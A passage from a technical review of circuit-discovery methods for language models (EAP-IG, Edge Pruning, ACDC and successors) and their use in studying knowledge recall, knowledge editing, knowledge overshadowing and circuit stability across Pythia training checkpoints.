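Here x stands for the token embeddings of the clean prompt and x′ for those of the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the model reads inputs that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. With m = 1, it reads only the clean prompt, and the method is the same as EAP. Five steps take about five times as long as one, but still far less time than ACDC. On the three tasks where they varied m, three steps gave faithful circuits, but two steps failed on greater-than. Averaging over these inputs also makes KL divergence usable, because the model's predictions on a blended input differ from those on the clean one.

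A small example shows how differently the methods can treat the same graph. Suppose a model outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is then also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and either input alone is enough to keep it at 1. The score is the output itself, and ACDC's threshold is 0.1.

ACDC first tests the edge from a. With a at 0 and b at 1, the output is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge. When it then tests the edge from b, the edge from a is already gone and the output falls to 0, so it keeps the edge from b. If it had started with b, it would have kept the edge from a instead.

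EAP uses the gradients on the clean prompt, where a + b is 2. A slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0 and both edges score 0.

EAP-IG moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together. The output rises until each input reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. With only five steps, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.4.

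| Method | Edge from a | Edge from b | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, testing a first | output stays at 1 | output falls to 0 | b only |
| EAP | score 0 | score 0 | neither |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | score 0.4 | score 0.4 | both |
| EAP-IG, many steps | score 0.5 | score 0.5 | both |

(The table leaves out the minus signs, which only indicate that corrupting an edge lowers the output.)

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that computes this function with two attention heads. ACDC kept one of the two inputs, and an older method that ranks nodes by their gradients kept neither.

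EAP's score of 0 correctly estimates the effect of corrupting either input alone. EAP-IG finds both edges because it measures the effect of each edge while the whole input changes. But its scores don't show whether the two inputs are substitutes. If the output were max(0, a + b − 1), the model would need both inputs, and EAP-IG with many steps would still give each a score of 0.5.

The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge individually and compared the true effects with the estimates. EAP-IG's errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's overall, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true one. But its scores correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, and it was better at picking out the 50 or so most important edges. Most edges hardly matter, so a method can rank them badly and still find a good circuit.

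They compared the circuits on six tasks:

- **Subject-verb agreement** showed the largest difference. EAP's circuits did not work at all with fewer than 1,000 edges, because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG gave this edge a high score.
- **Hypernymy**, in which the model should follow "diamonds, and other" with "gems", was the hardest task. With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reproduced the model's full performance, and EAP only about half of it.
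- **Countries and capitals** gave EAP-IG a lead of at least 0.2 in faithfulness at every size.
- **Greater-than** gave it a lead of about 0.1 among small circuits.
- **Gender bias**, in which the model chooses a pronoun for a profession, showed little difference. Both methods reached a faithfulness above 0.8.
- **IOI** was a failure for both when they used the logit difference. They levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

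In the larger models GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG was again at least as good as EAP wherever the two differed visibly. At that size, measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits took longer than calculating the scores, which had previously been the slowest step.

### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges an edge by the circuit that happens to remain when its turn comes, and the gradient methods give each edge a separate score. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, which works like a dimmer switch. A node i then receives

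input of i = Σ over earlier nodes j of [ z(j→i) · current output of j + (1 − z(j→i)) · corrupted output of j ]

At z = 1 the edge carries its normal signal, and at z = 0 it carries the corrupted one. Training changes the masks to reduce two quantities at once. One is the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model. The other is a penalty for having too few edges switched off:

penalty = λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

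Here s is the circuit's current sparsity, the share of edges it leaves out, and t is a target sparsity that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training to keep pushing s toward t.

Masks that settled at 0.5 would be no use, because an edge has to be either in the circuit or out of it. The method therefore draws each mask at random during training from a distribution that favours the two ends. It takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

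r = sigmoid( ⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α )
z = 1.2 · r − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Training adjusts log α separately for each edge. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range slightly beyond both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. After training, the edges with masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all of the node's outgoing edges together.

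They compared the method with ACDC and EAP on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each circuit leaving out about 96.6% of the edges. All the runs used one H100 GPU:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

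They calculate that a circuit choosing between the two names at random would have a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits here are both worse than guessing. ACDC was too slow to run on the larger set. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changed because the number of training steps stayed the same. Training used each prompt many times when there were 200, but most of them only once when there were 100,000.

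Edge Pruning's advantage depends on the task. With a single IOI template, or on a task with only "he" and "she" as answers, the older methods were about as faithful as Edge Pruning unless the circuits were very sparse. With 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness and performance using 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include EAP-IG in the comparison. Their EAP result is much worse than that of Hanna and colleagues, whose EAP circuits of similar size reached a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI. The two groups used different corrupted prompts and different rules for choosing edges from the scores, which may explain some of EAP's failure here.

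The largest model they pruned was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in much the same way. The pruning used 32 H100 GPUs. Even circuits this sparse were too large to interpret in full.

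A learned mask does not solve the problem of redundant inputs. In the min(1, a + b) example, a circuit with one edge matches the model as well as a circuit with two, and the penalty for size favours the smaller one. Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier method, which learns masks for nodes, on their two-head transformer, and it also kept only one of the two inputs.

### Newer ways to search

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 change what a researcher searches through, or how often the search has to start again.

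Accelerated path patching reduces the number of attention heads that path patching has to search. Andersen and colleagues start with a pruning method from model compression, which scores heads by the size of their weights and activations. On its own, this tends to discard heads that matter only for the task at hand, so they add a second version that multiplies the weights by the difference between a head's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The second version can miss necessary heads that behave the same way on both prompts, so the method keeps every head that either version selects. On average, this removes 56% of the heads before path patching begins.

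The method saves computation, but its circuits recovered less of the full model's logit difference than those found by ordinary path patching, with averages of 70% and 76% across five tasks and four models. The gap was wider on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the method found 19 heads that recovered 82% and ordinary path patching found 21 that recovered 97%. If the first stage discards a head that the circuit needs, the second stage cannot restore it. The search also leaves out the MLP layers, which makes it a poor choice for tasks such as recalling facts.

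*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) learns masks for nodes and ignores edges. The nodes range from whole attention and MLP blocks to single heads and single neurons, and one training run prunes at every size. If an MLP layer is masked out, all its neurons are removed too. The method used about 6 GB of memory on GPT-2 small, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP. But the result is only a list of nodes, with no information about what they send to each other.

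On IOI, the method kept 21 attention heads, compared with 41 for Edge Pruning. Its KL divergence was higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.36, though the logit differences were almost identical. It also kept all 12 MLP layers but removed a third of their hidden neurons, which a method that treats each MLP layer as a single node cannot do. For greater-than, it kept only five MLP layers and had the lowest divergence of the methods compared.

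The 21 heads include none of the S-inhibition or induction heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Those heads are all in layers 1 to 8, counting from 0, where the pruned circuit has no heads, according to the layer-by-layer counts that Haider and colleagues give. Yet the pruned model's logit difference was 3.20, slightly above the full model's 3.18. The corrupted prompts may explain this. If they keep the sentence template and change only the names, a removed S-inhibition head still passes on the *position* of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues found to be the more important part of its signal. The circuit would then still be using information from components it excludes.

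All the methods so far start from nothing for each new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single neural network to do the pruning for many tasks. For each task, EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The network then repeatedly chooses whether to cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one node, or stop. A batch of cuts needs only one forward pass to measure. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the change in

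w · (1 − edges kept / 3,000) − λ · max(0, target − faithfulness)

The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second heavily penalizes circuits whose faithfulness falls below a target slightly lower than the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together.

Khadka trained the network on twelve tasks (four variants each of IOI, greater-than and the Python task) and tested it on seven others. On prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997 without further training. It did less well on a simple logic problem, where the circuit had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.83. Brief extra training on that problem reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

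This is good evidence that some of the skill of pruning carries over from one task to another. However, a researcher who wants one circuit is still better off with a separate search for each task, which Khadka reports finds smaller circuits with less compute. The network also cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG left out of the first 3,000.

### When to stop

A search also needs a rule for when to stop, and the same scores can produce quite different circuits under different rules.

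ACDC uses **a threshold for each edge**, and so did Yao and colleagues in their work on factual knowledge. The threshold, τ, limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.01, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 0.9. The researcher also can't know the size of the circuit in advance. On the Python task, whose graph has 1,377 edges, Conmy and colleagues got a circuit of 258 edges with a divergence of 0.33 when τ was 0.005, and one of 34 edges with a divergence of 1.2 when τ was 0.095. Neither is the single correct circuit for the task, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a simpler explanation.

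Another rule is to keep **a fixed number of top-scoring edges**, as Syed and colleagues do. Ou and colleagues (2025) used it to follow circuits as models learned new facts. The rule makes circuits equal in size, so their structure is easier to compare, but they may not be equally faithful. The highest-scoring edges may also not connect to one another. When Hanna and colleagues selected 100 or 200 edges for subject-verb agreement by their EAP scores, many of the heads had no incoming edges, and removing those heads and everything that depended on them left no circuit.

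To reduce this problem, they build the circuit outwards from the output. At each step, they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a route to the output, though it may still lack an input.

Researchers can also look for **the smallest circuit that reaches a set share of the model's performance**. Hanna and colleagues set the share at 85% when they compared circuits for different tasks, and Tigges and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule to compare circuits across training and model size. The resulting circuits are about equally faithful but can differ greatly in size. Hanna and colleagues used 200 and 300 edges for two variants of greater-than, and many more for hypernymy. This rule is slower because researchers have to run and score circuits of many sizes. It can also favor circuits that omit components that work against the right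 answer. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced circuits that performed better than those based on real patching, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuits may lack some important heads with negative effects.

Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) kept only the strongest paths. They worked backwards from one feature, keeping the largest contributions at each step and tracing those further back. Every part of the resulting circuit belongs to a chain that a person can follow from beginning to end. However, the method discards all the weak paths, which together may contribute more than the few strong ones.

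## Yao et al.: circuits for facts a model already knows

In the IOI task, the model only has to choose the right name from the prompt and copy it. To complete "The official language of France is", a model has to recall a fact it learned in training. Earlier studies had mostly looked for such facts in individual MLP layers or neurons. Yao and colleagues looked for everything that helps the model recall a fact, including attention heads and the connections between components, and called this a **knowledge circuit**.

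### Building a circuit for one relation

Yao et al. treat each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. One circuit covers one relation, so the circuit for official languages has to work for Japan and Brazil as well as France. The facts come from an existing dataset of 47 relations in four groups: factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias. The bias group contains associations such as the gender a model connects with an occupation.

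The study covers GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The circuit scores below are for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. To build a circuit, Yao and colleagues chose facts the model already knew, meaning that the object was among its ten most likely next tokens. They then ran ACDC with zero ablation and scored each edge by its effect on the log probability of the right answer:

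score of an edge = log p(right answer, with the edge) − log p(right answer, without the edge)

ACDC removes the edge if this score is below the threshold τ. The sample code from Yao and colleagues, which builds the circuit for capital cities from 20 examples, sets τ to 0.01. At that setting, ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it lowers the answer's probability by at least 1% of its current value. They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 to find a suitable circuit size for each type of knowledge. Running ACDC on one relation took one to two days. The code now also offers EAP-IG, which takes three to four minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model about 20 times the size of GPT-2 medium.

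Zero ablation also disables the components a model needs to produce any sensible word, so a knowledge circuit has to include those components as well as the ones specific to the fact.

### How much the circuits reproduce

Yao and colleagues tested each circuit by running it with everything else in the model set to zero and calculating **Hit@10**, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the ten most likely next tokens. They did this for the examples used to build the circuit and for held-out examples of the same relation. On the examples used to build the circuits, the full model scored 1.00 for every relation except antonyms, where it scored 0.80.

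| Group | Relation | Edges | Circuit, building examples | Full model, held-out | Circuit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | antonym of an adjective | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| | first letter of a word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| | last letter of a word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Commonsense | category of an object | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| | colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
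| | place of work | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Factual | capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| | language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| | native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Bias | name and religion | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | occupation and gender | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
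| | name and birthplace | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| **Average** | | | **0.73** | **0.44** | **0.47** |

Yao and colleagues conclude that less than 10% of the graph can maintain "over 70%" of the model's performance. This matches the results on the examples used to build the circuits, where the circuits averaged 0.73 and the full model 0.98, a ratio of 74%. On held-out examples, the circuits averaged slightly more than the full model (0.47 versus 0.44), but they did much better on some relations and much worse on others. If each circuit's score is capped at the full model's score on its relation, the circuits' held-out average drops to 0.33, about three quarters of the full model's. The "over 70%" figure is therefore fair for the average, but it doesn't hold for every relation.

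The circuits also contain far fewer than 10% of the model's edges. GPT-2 medium has about 81,000 edges, counted the same way as the 11,611 in GPT-2 small, and the largest circuit in the table has 573 of them, or 0.7%. Random connected circuits of the same sizes scored 0.00 on every relation. This shows that not just any small subgraph would work, but it is a weak test, since a random 0.7% of the edges is unlikely to produce sensible text at all.

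Circuits for commonsense knowledge performed worst. The fruit circuit scored 0.13 on held-out examples, compared with 0.93 for the full model, and only 0.20 on the examples used to build it. The search therefore removed something the model needed. Many small losses, each below the threshold, may have added up.

For capital cities, the circuit was perfect on the examples used to build it, but both the circuit and the full model scored 0.00 on the held-out ones. Since the full model also failed, we can't tell from this result whether the circuit generalises. The full model's zero is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which counts all 24 capitals in the dataset as known to GPT-2 medium by the same Hit@10 measure.

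### Why some circuits beat the full model

On five of the 14 relations, the circuit did better on held-out examples than the model it came from. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit contains the relevant knowledge and that "noise from other components" hinders the full model.

The pruning rule offers a more specific explanation, because it depends on the sign of an edge's score. Suppose an edge favours a wrong answer, and removing it raises the probability of the right one from 0.20 to 0.25. Its score is log 0.20 − log 0.25 = −0.22, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC removes it. An edge whose removal lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.20 scores +0.22 and stays. The search therefore discards edges that count against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues describe this as a limitation of all the methods they compared, which optimise a single metric and so systematically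 miss components that harm performance.

These explanations are compatible, since in both of them something outside the circuit lowers the score, but they have different implications. The noise explanation suggests that pruning has uncovered what the model really knows. However, the pruning rule would remove harmful edges even if they were a regular part of the model's computation, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. A search that kept every edge with a large effect in either direction would show how much of the gain depends on the rule.

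Hit@10 may also overstate how well some circuits recall facts. In four of the five relations with gains, the answers are countries or languages, and there are few common ones. A circuit that raised the probability of all language names could often get the right one into the top ten without encoding which country has which language. This would not work for capital cities, because every country has a different one, and the circuit showed no gain on them.

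There is a further problem with the comparison. In four of the five relations, the full model's held-out score is far below the share of facts that the appendix counts as known:

| Relation | Known according to the appendix | Full model, held-out | Circuit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| antonym of an adjective | 80 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| country of a landmark | 600 of 836 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| language of a country | 24 of 24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
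| name and birthplace | 29 of 31 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Putting the known facts into the building set would leave harder ones for the test, which may explain part of the difference. But this cannot explain the result for languages if the model knows all 24. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the gains are weak evidence that pruning helps a model recall facts.

### From "France" to "French"

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of attention head that recur in their circuits:

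- A **mover head** attends from the last token to the subject, such as "France", and brings information about it to the position where the model answers.
- A **relation head** attends to the words that express the relation, such as "language", and writes related words to the residual stream.
- A **mixture head** attends to both the subject and the relation. In these experiments, it usually behaved like a mover head.

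Yao et al. illustrate the difference between mover heads and relation heads by ablating one head at a time. Ablating a mover head raised the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", so the model still produced a language, but its answer was less specific to France. When they ablated a relation head instead, words like "a" and "that" became more likely, and the model no longer favoured languages.

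In the circuit for "The official language of France is", heads 14.13, 14.7 and 15.0 send their output to MLP 17. Head 14.13 is a relation head that writes "language" and "Language", and head 14.7 is a mover head that attends to "France". After MLP 17, "French" is the top word when the residual stream at the last token is projected through the unembedding matrix. Two later heads, the relation head 18.14 and the mover head 20.6, then increase the probability of "French".

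In this example, Yao and colleagues conclude that mover head 14.7 extracts the answer, "French", from the subject's position, where earlier layers have already prepared it. An earlier account holds instead that a mover head copies the subject, "France", to the last position, and an MLP layer then converts it into "French". If that were so, "France" should have a noticeable probability at the last position before the conversion, but they found that it stayed close to zero in every layer. The output of head 14.7 also already contained "French", and the head had a direct edge to the model's output.

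The evidence for this is moderately good, since the reading of head 14.7 and its direct edge to the output both support it. However, much of it comes from the logit lens, which could miss a representation of "France" in another format. Yao et al. are more tentative about what activates the mover head. Most of the signal comes from another relation head, 7.14, which writes words such as "Arabic", but its role remains a hypothesis.

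Some heads appear in several circuits. Head 7.14 is also in the circuit for official currencies, and head 21.12 is in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and the birthplace a name suggests. The answer rises gradually through many layers in GPT-2 medium and large, but sharply within a few layers in TinyLlama, which also has fewer of these specialised heads.

### Single cases: edits, two-step questions and a wrong answer

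Yao and colleagues also used the circuits to examine **knowledge editing**, which changes a fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. They compared two methods, ROME and FT-M, on the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by", which GPT-2 medium does not complete with "Intel". ROME adds the fact by making a small calculated change to one MLP layer's weights, while FT-M fine-tunes one MLP layer to produce the new answer.

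Both edits worked when applied to layer 0, but in different ways. Before the edit, mover head 15.3 attended to "Controller" and wrote that word. After the ROME edit, the same head wrote "Intel", which became the top word by layer 15. ROME had evidently attached the new information to the subject, and the existing circuit carried it to the end. After fine-tuning, MLP 0 wrote "Intel" so strongly that it was the top word from the start. Yao and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they edited layers 6, 12 and 18. Both edits also made the model wrongly output "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server.

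Two-step questions caused a different failure. The researchers changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. The edited model answered "China". In the original model, a mover head had extracted the answer to the second step, but after the edit it extracted "China". In another example, the unedited model still gave the right answer when the researchers removed the first step from the question, leaving only the person and the second relation. This suggests that the model may not have been working through the two steps.

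In the last case, the model made a factual error. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", it output "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words had gained strength before layer 15, but mover head 15.10 then selected the wrong one. "Ringgit" recovered somewhat in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to change the output. This is a plausible account of one mistake. Showing that factual errors generally begin at a mover head would require counting how often they do across many mistakes, and testing whether correcting the head's output also corrects the answer.

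### Counted results: shared nodes and ablated heads

Yao and colleagues tested whether a two-step question uses the same components as its parts by counting the nodes and edges that the circuits share. The two-step circuit contained 83% of the nodes and 63% of the edges in the first step's circuit, and 70% of the nodes and 45% of the edges in the second step's. They also found that the circuits for the two directions of a relation between superheroes and people had a node overlap of about 70% and identical mover heads.

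These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits for unrelated facts overlap. With zero ablation, every circuit needs the general components for producing words, so even circuits for unrelated facts may share many nodes.

The strongest quantitative evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model gives better answers after seeing examples in the prompt. A model that fails to give the comparative form of an adjective may succeed after reading "The comparative form of small is smaller". With the example in the prompt, the circuit contained several additional heads that attended mainly to the example. Yao and colleagues ablated these heads and, for comparison, randomly chosen ones:

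| Relation | Original model | Additional heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparative of an adjective | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| sentiment of a word | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| phase of a substance | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| occupation and gender | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
| occupation of a person | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

The average score fell by about 26 points without the additional heads and by about 3 without random heads. This is good evidence that the search found heads the model relies on when it has an example to follow. But the models kept more than half of their original score in every row, so other components must also contribute.

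### CaKE and the two-step problem

In *CaKE* (circuit-aware knowledge editing), Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) returned to the failure on multi-step questions, using larger models. Several of them had worked on the knowledge circuits paper. They studied two-step prompts such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Their proposed mechanism has three stages. Early layers work out the intermediate answer, here "United States", at the end of the phrase about the person. Middle layers move it to the last token, together with the relation "capital". Later layers then find the final answer.

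To test this, they replaced the intermediate answer at the last token with another. In a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to "Renminbi". These swaps succeeded 85% of the time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the relation succeeded only about 55% of the time, so the evidence for that part of the mechanism is weaker.

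Yao et al. then looked at questions the models got wrong despite knowing both facts separately, and found two patterns. In Llama, the intermediate answer was detectable at the last token in 68% of correctly answered questions. For facts the model never managed to use in a two-step question, the figure was 18%, and the information typically arrived much later, around layer 21 of 32. The model had apparently failed to move it to the last token in time. For facts the model could use in some two-step questions but not others, the intermediate answer was present 60% of the time, but its signal seemed to be too weak, since the final answer was detectable in only 23% of cases, compared with 57% for correctly answered questions.

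Interventions supported this distinction. Copying the intermediate answer directly to the last token usually helped more with the first kind of failure. Feeding a later layer's activation back into an earlier layer, to strengthen information already in place, helped more with the second kind.

The same mechanism explains why edits to a single part of the model often fail. ROME edits an early layer, so the edit takes effect when the subject is in the prompt. If the edited fact is needed for the second step, its subject emerges only in later layers, after the edited layer has run. WISE edits late layers, and the model may have finished the first step before reaching them. In line with this, ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

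CaKE generates training sentences that require the new fact in different parts of the model. It then fine-tunes all layers instead of editing a circuit, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. If the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan, in one exercise this person wears green and the task is to give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, Japan is on page 6 of a book and the task is to give the page on which the person's country appears.

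On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CaKE scored 57.3% on a benchmark of questions with two to four steps, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 27.6% for LoRA training on the plain facts. ROME answered 86.8% of the individual steps correctly, so its problem was clearly in using the new fact. CaKE's scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The plain LoRA model was not trained on multi-step questions, so part of CaKE's advantage may come from that kind of training rather than from any effect on particular circuits. CaKE's advantage over LoRA was also smaller on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 65.4% to 53.2%.

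Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, object that CaKE still relies on the model to reorganise itself. Their method, MCircKE, uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for a multi-step question and then restricts LoRA training to the components in that circuit. Trained only on the edited fact, it beat CaKE on multi-step questions in three models:

| Model | LoRA | CaKE | MCircKE |
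|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

The large gap between LoRA and MCircKE suggests that the circuit is useful for choosing where to edit. But Zhao and colleagues build the prompt for the circuit search from the chain of facts behind the multi-step question, so MCircKE uses information about the question that ordinary LoRA does not. MCircKE's lead over CaKE also shrinks from 15 points to 3 as the models get larger, and in GPT-2 large it recalled the edited fact less often than CaKE did (64.9% compared with 71.7%).

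### Knowledge overshadowing

Other researchers adapted knowledge circuits to study a particular kind of error. In **knowledge overshadowing**, a model gives the answer to a common question when asked a similar but rarer one. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, use invented facts to study it. For instance, five training sentences give the energy output of a fictional engine under different conditions as "Pure Nova", while one gives it as "Quantum Flux" after a cold ignition. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Pure Nova" for a cold ignition too. They measure it as

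relative overshadowing = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens arranged in this pattern. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0. Larger models and greater imbalances between common and rare facts made the error appear and disappear sooner. Larger datasets made it appear sooner but last longer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how much rare facts contribute to the training loss. They contribute little at first, so training mostly improves the model on common facts. Once the model has learned those, rare facts make up more of the loss, and the errors on them start to disappear.

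To build circuits, they used a gradient method like EAP-IG, with the rare question as the clean prompt and the common one as the corrupted prompt. As overshadowing declined, the circuits gained heads that attended strongly to the words distinguishing the two questions, and they lost some of these heads when overshadowing increased. This is consistent with the idea that the model errs when it ignores the distinguishing words, but the correlation does not show that the heads cause the decline in overshadowing.

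They also tried to correct the error by running the circuit in place of the model. For each question, they searched for the number of edges at which the circuit most favoured the rare answer over the common one. In one example from Pythia-410M, the full model gave the common answer a probability of 92%, while the selected circuit ranked the right answer first, with a probability of 51%. The right answer also came first in the other three examples they list.

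Here the circuit outperforms the full model because the search selected it for doing so. The examples show that some subgraph of the model can produce the right answer, but not that the full model had stored it and other components interfered. The procedure also requires a new search for every question and must identify the overshadowed answer first. Huang and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to future work, so how often the correction succeeds is unknown.

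## Tigges et al.: the same tasks across training and model size

Yao and colleagues looked for circuits in models that had finished training. But developers often keep training a model or fine-tune it for a new purpose, and widely used models are far larger than GPT-2 medium. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, therefore studied four tasks throughout training in models of different sizes. They conclude that the individual attention heads in a circuit change while the algorithm stays the same.

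### Models, pruning rule and tasks

Tigges and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that share their training data and general architecture. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model, called checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 are 1,000 steps apart. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so training covers 300 billion by the last checkpoint. The team looked for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion.

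ACDC would have been too slow for so many circuits, so Tigges et al. scored the edges with EAP-IG. They then used a binary search to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The search covers sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges, and it starts by testing a circuit from the middle of that range. If the circuit reaches 80%, the search continues among the smaller sizes, and otherwise among the larger ones. In a graph like GPT-2 small's, with 32,491 edges, about 11 tests are enough to choose among the 1,600 or so sizes. Adding an edge can lower performance, but the search assumes that it never does, so it may miss a smaller circuit that also reaches 80%.

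| Task | Clean prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to → "Mary" | … Mary gave a drink to | logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't → "he" | "Mary" in place of "Paul" | logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 → 33 or later | 1701 in place of 1732 | probability difference | 200 |
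| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → "are" | The key on the cabinet | probability difference | 200 |

The logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong answer. Greater-than and subject-verb agreement have several of each, so for these tasks the score is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. For a war that began in 1732, it is

score = [p(33) + … + p(99)] − [p(00) + … + p(32)]

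A model that gives 90% of its probability to valid years and 4% to invalid ones scores 0.86. Tigges and colleagues would have preferred logits here too, because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer.

### When abilities and heads appear

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same scores, but larger models did not always learn faster. On greater-than, every model above 160 million parameters learned at about the same rate. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned only about as fast as Pythia-160M.

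Tigges and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention heads, but only for IOI and greater-than, because the other two tasks depend mostly on MLP layers. Two of the four head types they tracked, induction heads and name movers, are known from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The other two come from separate studies.

A **successor head** moves one step along a familiar sequence. When it attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested for this by calculating what a head would write if it attended only to a given number, day, month or letter. They counted it as a successor head if, for more than half of the items, it promoted the next item more than any other in the sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Successor heads also favour later items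 over earlier ones, which should help with the greater-than task. In ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helped to predict acronyms.

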